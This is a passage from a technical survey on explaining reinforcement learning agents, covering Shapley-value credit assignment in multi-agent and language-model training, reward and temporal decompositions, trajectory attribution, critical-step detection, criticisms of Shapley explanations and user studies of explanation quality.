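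In another of their examples, two agents deliver objects in a grid world, and a language model gives them instructions as the planner. When one agent picks up a different object, the planner changes its instructions, but the planner's Shapley value is 0. This is because the game directly sets the delivery agent's later actions to those it would have taken after receiving the new instructions, so including the planner in the coalition changes nothing. A limitation of this game is that an agent that only gives instructions can't receive credit, however important its instructions are.

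In *Shapley Machine*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train teams that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They design the learning algorithm so that each agent's value estimate satisfies the Shapley axioms, which lets them avoid evaluating coalitions. They have to assume that larger coalitions correspond to predictions that use more steps of actual reward. Their algorithm generally improved on the only earlier method for this problem, but the shares depend on that assumption and not on what happens when an agent is missing.

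### Training language models

Credit assignment is also a problem in training language models, because a model may write hundreds of words or work through many steps before it receives a single reward. Several recent methods use Shapley values to divide this reward, but some replace the Shapley formula with a rule that takes less computation.

The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose a question requires two facts. Worker A finds one, and workers B and C each find the other. The payoff is 1 for a correct answer, which requires A and at least one of B and C.

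| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Leave one out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add in the order A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Owen value, with B and C grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Leave-one-out credits each player with the loss from removing that player alone. B and C receive nothing because each can replace the other, like the signs for the two attempts in the earlier example.

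*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method called SHARP that uses this rule. A planner splits a question into smaller tasks and hands them to workers, which use tools such as web search. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's part of the record and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The paper describes the credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but SHARP considers only one coalition for each worker. The planner receives a multiple of the average of its workers' positive credits rather than its own marginal contribution.

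SHARP also adds a reward for a correct answer, shared by the planner and workers, and a reward for using tools properly. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts, it scored 50.8%, compared with 47.0% for a similar system without individual credits. The score was 47.6% when only the planner received individual credits and 48.0% when only the workers did. So individual credit helped, but the paper doesn't compare its rule with actual Shapley values.

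After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The rest, about 83%, had no effect when masked. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these calls may be redundant or neutral, and so candidates for pruning. But the rule can't distinguish a useless worker from one whose work another worker duplicated. In the example, removing every worker with zero credit would remove both B and C, and the answer would be wrong.

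In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) evaluate more coalitions. They train language models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a finished text. The players are words or parts of words, phrases, or whole sentences. To find a coalition's payoff, they blank out the rest of the text and score what is left with the reward model.

One way to evaluate fewer coalitions is to arrange the pieces of text in nested groups and calculate Owen values. Owen values average over fewer orders because the members of a group always join one after another, which lowers the number of evaluations from about $2^N$ to about $N^2$ for $N$ pieces. But the result depends on the grouping. In the example with three workers, putting B and C in one group lowers A's credit from 2/3 to 1/2.

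The payoff also differs from the one in Li and colleagues' method, because the language model can't write a different continuation when a phrase is blanked out. The credits therefore explain the reward model's score for a finished text, much as a prediction explanation explains a value estimate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that letting the language model fill in the missing text would be better, but they use blanks to make the calculation practical. The method also assumes that the reward model can score incomplete text sensibly. This assumption fails if the reward model only checks a final answer.

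These limitations don't change which policy is best. The credits spread the reward over the generation of a text, but they add up to its original score, and there is normally no discounting, so every finished text has the same return as before.

Cao and colleagues compared this with giving the whole reward at the end. The average reward rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries, and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. These scores come from the same kind of reward model that guided training, so a comparison judged by another language model is more convincing. That model preferred the new summaries 61% of the time and the new responses to instructions 56% of the time. Calculating credit for every word was so slow that, for the same computing time, it had no advantage over a faster rule based on the reward model's attention weights. Calculating credit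 for phrases gave higher rewards than the other methods for the same computing time, but each method was run only once.

Bao and colleagues, who reject differences between successive value estimates as credits for reasoning steps, use a path-based rule instead. They first train a network $V$ to predict from numerical representations of all the steps whether the answer is correct. Then they gradually change every representation from a blank $b$ to its actual value $x_t$ and add up each step's effect along the way:

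$$\delta_t = (x_t - b)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} V\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0, where everything is blank, to 1, where everything has its actual value. The credits of the steps and the question add up to the prediction for the full solution minus the prediction for the blank one.

This rule sometimes gives the Shapley value, but not always. Suppose two steps have representations that go from 0 to 1, and the prediction is their product. Each step then receives 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. If the prediction is instead the square of the first number times the second, all four coalitions have the same payoffs, so the Shapley values are still 1/2. But the path-based credits are 2/3 and 1/3, because they also depend on predictions for partly blank steps, which correspond to no actual text. Bao and colleagues say in their appendix that the result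 is inspired by the Shapley value but is not a full classical Shapley value.

The method doesn't use the sizes of these credits in the final reward either, only their signs. It discards a sign if removing the step and checking for interactions with nearby steps gives the opposite one. It also checks whether other solutions with similar steps tended to succeed. A final network learns from both signals to score individual steps, so its scores don't add up to the reward.

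On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, differences between successive value estimates gave an average score of 35.5 out of 100. The path-based credits raised it to 50.2, the check on their signs to 55.4, and the comparison with other solutions to 60.0. The method also helped choose among 32 computer programs written for the same problem. The chosen program was correct 52.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% when every step of a training example received the same label. These gains show that the signs of the credits are useful for training, but not that the sizes are right, since finding a mistake doesn't require knowing how much each of the other steps contributed.

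## Which other methods explain return over many steps?

Shapley values divide a return among features or actions by comparing what happens with and without them. Other methods split the expected return into the rewards that make it up, which requires no such comparison. Two further families of methods identify either the training data behind a decision or the steps of an episode where the agent's choice matters most.

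In the first of the three rooms, the exit agent's value of 0.81 comes entirely from one reward, three actions ahead. A second agent, the door agent, moves through a similar building where it receives a reward of about 0.299 for each correct door and nothing for leaving. Its value in the first room is also 0.81.

| Discounted reward after | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
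| Exit agent | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Door agent | 0.299 | 0.269 | 0.242 | 0.81 |

The value alone doesn't distinguish the two agents, but they earn different types of reward at different times.

### Types of reward

Many reward functions are sums of several terms, such as points for progress and a penalty for crashing. The agent usually receives only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed giving it the terms separately. If the reward is a sum over types $c$, so is the action value:

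$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $q_c^\pi$ is the expected return from rewards of type $c$ alone. For the exit agent, leaving accounts for 0.81 and doors for 0, and these values are reversed for the door agent.

Treating the reward types as players would give Shapley values equal to the components. Every component describes the same policy, so each type adds the same amount whatever order it joins in. For the same reason, the components don't show what the agent would have done if it had trained without one type of reward.

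An earlier algorithm for learning the components, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), updates each one as if the agent would next take the best action for that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action with the highest total value, $a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c q_c(s',a')$, and move every component towards $r_c + \gamma q_c(s',a^+)$. They prove that this converges to the correct components when the agent stores its values in a table.

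They tested the neural-network version on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the exact components. Over five training runs, its error fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. HRA calculated the gold values as if the agent would go for the gold next and the treasure values as if it would take the treasure, so their sum was more than any single policy could earn.

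To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the second action's components from the first's. If there are many types of reward, they shorten the list of advantages to the smallest set that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose one road is better than another by 5 for time, 4 for fuel and 1 for comfort, but worse by 6 for tolls and 1 for wear. The disadvantages total 7, so time and fuel, which total 9, are enough to justify the choice. Both are needed, because tolls alone would outweigh either one. The short explanation therefore lists time and fuel as advantages and tolls as a disadvantage.

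In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent earns 100 for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also receives extra rewards to guide learning, called shaping rewards, such as a reward for slowing down. Near the landing pad, the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the true reward hardly influences the agent's decisions.

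This conclusion goes too far because the comparison changes one action, after which the agent follows its usual policy. If a skilled agent can recover from one missed burn, the crash component will be nearly the same for both actions, even if the crash penalty strongly shaped the policy during training.

The decomposition was more clearly useful for finding a bug that is hard to notice in the total. Some of HRA's estimates for penalties were large and positive, even though penalties can only lower the return. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the optimizer, which produced small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplified.

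*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended reward decomposition to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines it with short summaries of an agent's behaviour, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several other combinations. All of these methods need a reward function with meaningful parts. The three-room task has only one type of reward, so for that agent the decomposition just returns the value of 0.81.

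### When the rewards arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the value by time step instead. For each action, the agent's network outputs the next $N$ expected rewards and one number for everything after them:

$$q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+k+1} \mid s,a] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=N}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \Bigm| s,a\Bigr]$$

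In training, the target for the first output is the reward the agent just received. The target for each later output is the discounted value of the output before it in the next state. The last output's target also includes its own discounted value in that state. With $N = 3$, the exit agent's rewards are (1, 0, 0) in room three, (0, 0.9, 0) in room two and (0, 0, 0.81) in room one. Each room further back moves the reward one place to the right and multiplies it by 0.9.

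In an example from Towers and colleagues, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the two values are close, at 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down. Splitting each value by time step gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for flying up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for flying down. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

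In their main experiment, they retrained existing agents for three Atari games to output the separate rewards. They varied the number of outputs and repeated each run three times. The new agents came close to or exceeded the originals' scores. With 25 predicted rewards, one scored 399 in Breakout against the original's 387, and another 1,444 in Space Invaders against 1,324. Training was about 10% slower.

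The action values, summed over time, also came close to those of the original agents. But a close sum doesn't show that the timing is right, and Towers and colleagues have no exact rewards to compare with. The timing does look plausible in Space Invaders, where the agent can shoot only periodically and expects a reward every 8 or 9 steps.

An expected reward also combines size with probability. Suppose a single reward of 0.897 is equally likely to arrive after any of three actions. The expected rewards are then the same as the door agent's, although this agent receives only one reward. In Space Invaders, the rewards furthest ahead are similarly spread over several steps. If every reward is 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it is 1, but even then the split doesn't show whether two possible rewards are alternatives or can both arrive.

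Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, apply the same idea to any outcome, including events such as running out of fuel. Let $F_h(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of an outcome from step 0 to step $h$. The expected outcome at step $h$ is then

$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{F_h(s,a) - F_{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

They learn the sums $F_h$ from experience that any sufficiently varied policy has collected, so they can also explain actions the agent wouldn't choose. If every step produces exactly one event and event $c$ always earns $r_c$, we can split the value by time and type together:

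$$q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \sum_c r_c\, P_{h,c}(s,a)$$

where $P_{h,c}$ is the probability of event $c$ at step $h$.

In their test environment, a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. On each move, the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which still burns fuel. In one position with 10 units of fuel, it will probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and deliver the passenger between steps 23 and 29. A single value for each position wouldn't show this change of plan.

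Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones in the states from 10,000 episodes, and repeated this ten times. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, and they call the explanations reliable and trustworthy. But the largest errors were much bigger. For the probability of failure, they averaged 0.17 for actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for actions it didn't. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel, so an error of 0.34 changes the expected reward by 34 points, more than the 30 points for collecting and delivering the passenger.

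A forecast must also stop after some number of steps, $H$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part of the value beyond $H$ steps is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Bringing this below 0.1 takes 44 steps with a discount of 0.9, but 688 steps with 0.99. Towers and colleagues keep the remainder as a separate output, but it can be most of the value. Their examples use 40 steps and a discount of 0.99, so an agent that earned the same reward at every step would have 67% of its value in the remainder.

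### Adding the features

These splits show which rewards an agent expects, but not which features its expectation depends on. Shapley values can supply the missing part. As Beechey and colleagues note for ordinary models, a prediction with several outputs can have separate Shapley values for each output. Linearity, which already let us split feature $i$'s share in the return by time step, also lets us split it by type of reward:

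$$\phi_i = \sum_c \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \phi_i^{(c,k)}$$

where $\phi_i^{(c,k)}$ is its share in the expected reward of type $c$ after $k$ further steps. The formula holds for prediction and outcome explanations, even if the agent can revisit the state. For an outcome explanation, every component must use the same masked policy. If each type of reward had its own, we would repeat HRA's mistake.

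The split can reveal effects that cancel in the total. In room one, the room number's share of the predicted return was −0.093, which looks small.

| Discounted reward after | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing visible | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.903 |
| Prediction in room one | 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Share of the room number | −0.333 | −0.300 | 0.540 | −0.093 |

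The room number rules out an early reward and makes the later one certain. These are large changes, but they nearly cancel.

The same can happen with types of reward. At the first road junction, both roads gave a return of 8, so the sign's direction and distance had outcome shares of 0. Suppose the returns stay the same, but the right-hand road's return includes penalties of 1 for time and 1 for tolls, while the left-hand road's includes a penalty of 2 for time. A vehicle that sees the sign turns right, and one that doesn't see it turns right half the time. Seeing the sign therefore lowers the average time penalty by 0.5 and raises the average toll penalty by 0.5. Under conditional averaging, each feature has a share of 0.25 in the time component and −0.25 in the toll component. These shares cancel in the total, so the total doesn't show a trade-off that the vehicle's owner might care about.

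So far, researchers have made this combination with measures of importance other than Shapley values. Towers and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Breakout, the agent's prediction of the next reward depended mainly on the ball, while its prediction of the reward 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate mask over the image for each reward component. In Ms. Pac-Man, one mask highlights the ghosts, another the energy pills and a third the dots. Neither method measures how much return the agent would lose without the highlighted information.

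### Tracing a decision to training data

An agent's past experience can also explain its decisions. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) work with agents that learn only from recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. They use a sequence model to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers and cluster similar trajectories. Then they retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.

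To explain an action, the method finds the retrained agent whose choice in that state differs most from the original agent's, and shows the user a few trajectories from the cluster that was left out of its training data. If several agents are tied, it uses the cluster whose removal changes the data least. The method needs the training data and enough computing power to retrain all the agents. The trajectories it shows need not be close to the state in question. In a small grid, for example, it attributed a move partly to trajectories that never passed through the agent's cell.

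In the submarine game Seaquest, 717 trajectories were divided into short pieces, which were grouped into eight clusters. The table shows the original agent and three of the eight retrained agents.

| Cluster removed | Estimated return from the start | Decisions that changed | Decisions attributed to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
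| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's estimated return matches or exceeds all the others, but removing cluster 5 or 7 raised the estimate. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) is a reproducibility study of this work. One of the claims it set out to verify is that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimate.

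The two clusters that raised the estimate also received more than half of the attributions, while the one that mattered most for the return received almost none. The rule for ties probably explains this. Removing any of the eight clusters changed at least 89% of the decisions, so most clusters are tied in most states if every change of action counts equally. Clusters 5 and 7 are the two whose removal changes the data least. We also can't tell how many decisions would have changed after retraining on the same data with a different random seed. We can therefore learn little from this result about which experience produced the return.

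Removing one cluster at a time also misses experiences that can replace each other. Shapley values would account for them, but eight clusters form 256 coalitions, and each would need its own trained agent.

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments rather than whole trajectories, because a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. *TREX* (2026) develops trajectory explanations for agents with more than one objective.

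### Finding the critical steps

A developer reviewing a long episode may first want to know where to look. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an early method that uses the agent's action values to select the states with the greatest potential effect on future rewards. If we measure this effect by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, the gaps in the three rooms are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Room three then looks the most critical, although a mistake in any room lowers the return from the start by the same 0.81.

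*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) learns the importance of each step from the final results of episodes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result from the similarity between episodes and steps. Guo and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated control tasks. According to *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model works poorly on long episodes, and EDGE has to fit a new model for every new episode.

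StateMask trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a different, randomly chosen one. If $\eta$ is the expected return from the start, the mask minimizes

$$\bigl|\,\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{original agent})\,\bigr|$$

while still replacing at least a set fraction of the actions. A step is critical if the mask leaves it alone. In Pong, for instance, the agent can move at random while the ball is travelling away from it, but not when it is about to hit the ball. The method doesn't need the agent's value function or the inside of its policy network. It does need an environment in which to run the masked agent.

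Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with earlier methods on ten tasks, from balancing a pole to StarCraft II and Connect Four. They report that it identified the critical steps with significantly higher fidelity. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask's scores to help agents whose training has stalled, and *MAGIC-MASK* extends the method to groups of agents that share information about masked states.

A mask finds one set of actions that can all be replaced without changing the return, but it doesn't measure what each action contributes. In the earlier task with two attempts, an agent that reads the signs succeeds on the first attempt and never needs the second. If the mask replaces the first action and leaves the second alone, the agent fails once and then succeeds. The return is still 1, so the first step counts as unimportant. But an ordinary episode consists of only that step, so the mask would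 find nothing critical in it.

Failures can be just as hard to locate. The faulty agent that follows the arrow in rooms one and two but takes the wrong door in room three always earns 0. If a mask replaces every action, the agent leaves through the wrong door in room one and also earns 0, so no step counts as critical, including the faulty one.

Critical steps can still help a developer choose which states to compute feature shares for, since doing so for every state in a long episode would take a lot of compute. StateMask could pick out the moments before the paddle meets the ball, and an outcome explanation could then show which features the agent needs there. A developer should also explain some states that the mask marks as unimportant, to avoid missing steps like those in the last two examples.

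## How can one tell whether an attribution of return is correct and useful?

An attribution of return can go wrong in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The numbers may be inaccurate. They may be accurate but measure something other than what the user wanted to know. Or they may measure the right thing and still not help anyone understand or improve the agent.

### Are the numbers accurate?

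The most direct test is to compare the shares with exact ones in an environment small enough that the exact shares can be calculated. FastSVERL's shares of return did well when Beechey and Şimşek tested them this way, but the environments had at most 53 states.

In large environments, developers usually have only the training loss to go by, and a low loss does not show that an attribution is correct. Suppose a network estimates payoffs in the three rooms, and its estimate of the return from room one with the arrow hidden is 0.7 instead of 0.405. A second network that learns shares from these payoffs will give the arrow 0.11 and the room number 0. The second network's loss is zero because these shares fit the estimated payoffs perfectly, but the arrow's true share is 0.405.

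Some exact shares can be known even in the largest games. In the six-guess version of Mastermind, the sixth row of the board is still empty when the agent makes its last guess. Its six features therefore never change, so their exact shares are 0 on every board, and any other value is an approximation error. Beechey and Şimşek report that the unused rows had a neutral influence on the board they examined, and they take this as a sign that the approximation satisfies the nullity axiom. The sixth row passes this test, but the fifth row can't be used to test nullity, because an empty fifth row rules out the boards that precede the sixth guess, so its exact share need not be 0.

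### Plausible stories in Taxi and Minesweeper

Calculating every coalition exactly doesn't prevent mistakes in reporting the results. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained an agent that drives a taxi on a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. It loses 10 points for attempting a pickup in the wrong place. The features are the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the published shares of the return were much larger for y than for x.

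In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two shares, and that x contributes more than y. The paper had given a sensible reason for y's larger share. If the taxi sees that x is 4 but doesn't see y, it could be in any of five squares, and in one of them it would try to pick up the passenger. Seeing y rules out this mistake, which would lower its return. They consider the original discussion partly right but based on too few of the coalitions.

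We can work out which coalitions would have settled the matter. For any two features $i$ and $j$,

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl(w(K \cup \{i\}) - w(K \cup \{j\})\bigr)$$

With four features, finding out whether x or y has the larger share takes four comparisons. Each compares an agent that sees x but not y with one that sees y but not x. The comparisons differ in what else the two agents see: the passenger's location, the destination, both, or neither. The story about the pick-up covers only the first agent's mistakes, so it could not show which share was larger.

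Beechey and colleagues were more careful with Minesweeper. In their second position, the closed squares that hid the mines had negative shares in the return. They suggested that seeing such a square closed makes the agent more likely to open it, and said that hypotheses like this must be tested. They then calculated each closed square's share in the probability of opening that square. All these shares were positive, which they took as support for the hypothesis.

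But this test could not have failed. The agent can never open a square that is already open, so the states where square $a$ is open add nothing to the average probability of opening it. If $w(K)$ is that average when the agent sees the features in $K$, then

$$w(K) = \Pr(a \text{ is closed} \mid s_K)\; w(K \cup \{a\})$$

A probability is at most 1, so seeing that $a$ is closed can never lower $w$, whatever the agent has learned.

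The return also depends on slightly different probabilities, because the masked agent has to choose among squares that are closed in the actual position. Suppose the average policy gives 0.1 to a mined square, 0.2 to a safe one and 0.7 to squares that are already open. Seeing that the mined square is closed might change these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The mined square's probability has doubled, but it is 1/3 in both cases after rescaling over the closed squares, so the agent is no more likely to hit the mine.

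A test that could fail would multiply each square's share in the rescaled probabilities by the value of opening that square. Boards never recur in Minesweeper, so these products must add up to the outcome share, and the largest products show where that share comes from. The first position shows why the values matter. Seeing one mined square closed made the agent more likely to open it, yet that square had no negative share in the return. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing it closed raised the probability of the best move much more.

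Explanations of reinforcement learning agents often go untested. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that are important to a game-playing agent. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues found that researchers who drew conclusions from these maps seldom tested those conclusions by intervening in the game.

### Criticisms of Shapley explanations

Critics have also questioned whether Shapley values measure importance at all. Most of their arguments concern ordinary models, but many carry over to return.

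In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that conditional and marginal averaging over hidden features both have serious faults. Marginal averaging depends on a model's outputs for impossible inputs, and they cite models built to discriminate on real data while appearing fair in such explanations. A policy could pass an audit in the same way, since its actions in states it never reaches don't affect its return.

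They also show that conditional averaging gives different shares when we list the same information twice. In state 1 of Gridworld-B, the return is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only y, and 6 with only x or with both. If we add copies of y to the observation, the agent behaves as before, but the shares change.

| Times y appears | Share of x | Total share of y and its copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
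| 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With four copies, the row seems to matter more than the column. This is a problem for robots, which often have several sensors measuring nearly the same thing.

One answer is the asymmetric Shapley value of Frye and colleagues, which can require y to join before its copies. The copies then get nothing, as Kumar and colleagues write, but their claim that the other shares stay the same does not always hold. If y appears twice and the three remaining orders have equal weight, x gets 3.33 instead of 4. Treating y and its copies as a single player restores the original shares.

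Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether shares can be used to predict how a model responds to a small change in a feature. They consider methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the output minus its average over some reference data, and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. They prove that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, users of these methods can't be sure of predicting the response better than by random guessing.

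Suppose a cart observes only one feature, its position. At position 5 its value estimate is 3, and the average over the states it visits is 2, so the position's share is 1. The share would be the same whether the estimate was rising, falling or flat around position 5. Changing the estimates far from position 5 would change the average, and therefore the share, even if the estimates nearby stayed the same.

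The theorem applies directly to prediction explanations that use marginal averaging. Conditional averaging generally doesn't treat correlated features separately, but it agrees with marginal averaging when features are independent, so it doesn't avoid the problem. For outcome explanations, the payoff with no features visible isn't the average value of the states the agent visits. But if the agent can't revisit state $s$, the shares are those of an ordinary function of another state $s'$, namely the return from $s$ if the agent acts there as it would in $s'$. An outcome share therefore can't show whether a slightly higher sensor reading would raise or lower the return.

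A defender of outcome shares can reply that they measure what the agent gains from seeing a feature, and were never meant to show what would happen if the feature had another value. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can work better than a general-purpose attribution.

A third criticism comes from Huang and Marques-Silva. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that determines the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples where irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones have a value of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

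Both problems occur with return. In state 2 of Gridworld-B, seeing x alone determines the agent's move and seeing y alone does not, so y is irrelevant in this sense, yet its outcome share is −0.17. For the opposite case, suppose an agent chooses one door per episode and earns 1 if that door is correct. The arrow points to the correct door in room A and to the wrong one in room B. The agent knows this and always succeeds. Out of 100 episodes, 60 are in room A (15 with a left arrow, 45 with a right arrow) and 40 are in room B (5 left, 35 right). The payoffs in room A with a left arrow are as follows:

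| Visible features | Probability of going left, and expected return |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| room | 0.25 |
| arrow | 0.75 |
| room and arrow | 1 |

The room lowers the return by 0.25 when added first and raises it by 0.25 when added second, so its share is 0. The arrow's share is 0.5. Yet the agent needs to know the room to be sure of choosing the right door.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, and suggests that the formula counts some coalitions it should leave out. One can reply that 0 is the correct average of −0.25 and 0.25, and that relevance and average contribution are different properties. Even so, a user may misread a share of 0 as "the agent doesn't need this". Publishing the payoffs along with the shares would prevent this, at least when there are few features.

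*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete. Suppose we train the road-sign vehicle twice, and one version learns to use the arrow and the other the distance. A faithful ranking puts the arrow first for one vehicle and the distance first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the vehicles or tie the two features, as conditional averaging does. This matters more to someone who wants to know which part of the sign such vehicles need than to someone explaining one particular vehicle.

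### Do explanations help people?

Even a correct explanation may not help its reader. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate feature attributions by computation and have rarely tested whether more correct attributions improve human understanding. A survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents found user studies in only 16.

In the most informative recent study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of these agents and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be right 25%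 of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two forward-looking explanations did best. But much of the reward forecast's score came from the agent that tried to lose a life. People identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time because it was the only one with negative predicted rewards. They identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, so the map consistently misled people.

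Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. They felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they answered correctly only about half as often. When they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task confusing and that they should have checked participants' attention throughout. None of the four explanations used Shapley values, so the results don't show how well people would understand shares of return.

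They do cast doubt on studies that rely on ratings. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, rated diagrams of cause and effect highly for understanding and reliability. This shows that they liked the diagrams, but they could have done so without understanding the agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a better design that collected ratings and also counted correct answers to prediction questions.

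Qian and colleagues used SHAP in their work on Atari agents, but their study of 50 people measured whether participants could follow a decision tree, not whether Shapley values helped them. Participants had to work out which action the tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man and then rate their trust in it. The four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the first split in the published tree uses feature 13, so nobody could trace that tree from the questions.

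Comparing people who see an explanation with people who don't would measure its benefit more directly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial that tested whether explanations help people find the causes of an agent's failures, in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) used smaller groups, dividing 38 people, most of them keen gamers, into a control group of 14 and groups of 14 and 10 who received text or audio explanations. With 14 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation.

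The SVERL and FastSVERL papers both name user studies as future work. Return shares would suit such a study well because a simulator can check the answers to some questions about them. For example, participants could predict which sensor failure would reduce the agent's return the most. One group could receive the correct shares and another could receive shares with two features swapped, as in the Taxi example. If both groups found their explanations equally convincing, we would know not to rely on how convincing an explanation seems.

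### Checks to run on an explanation

A user with a simulator can check an attribution by hiding the feature with the largest share and measuring the return over enough episodes to tell a real drop from chance. In the example with rooms A and B, hiding the arrow lowers the return from 1 to 0.25, which confirms that the agent depends on it. The drop needn't equal the share, because the share also averages over cases where other features are hidden. The user should therefore hide some low-ranked features too. In the same example, hiding the room lowers the return from 1 to 0.75, although its share is 0.

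Some features can replace each other, as the arrow and the distance can at the second road junction. The user should therefore also hide pairs of features that carry similar information, or whole groups that come from the same sensor.

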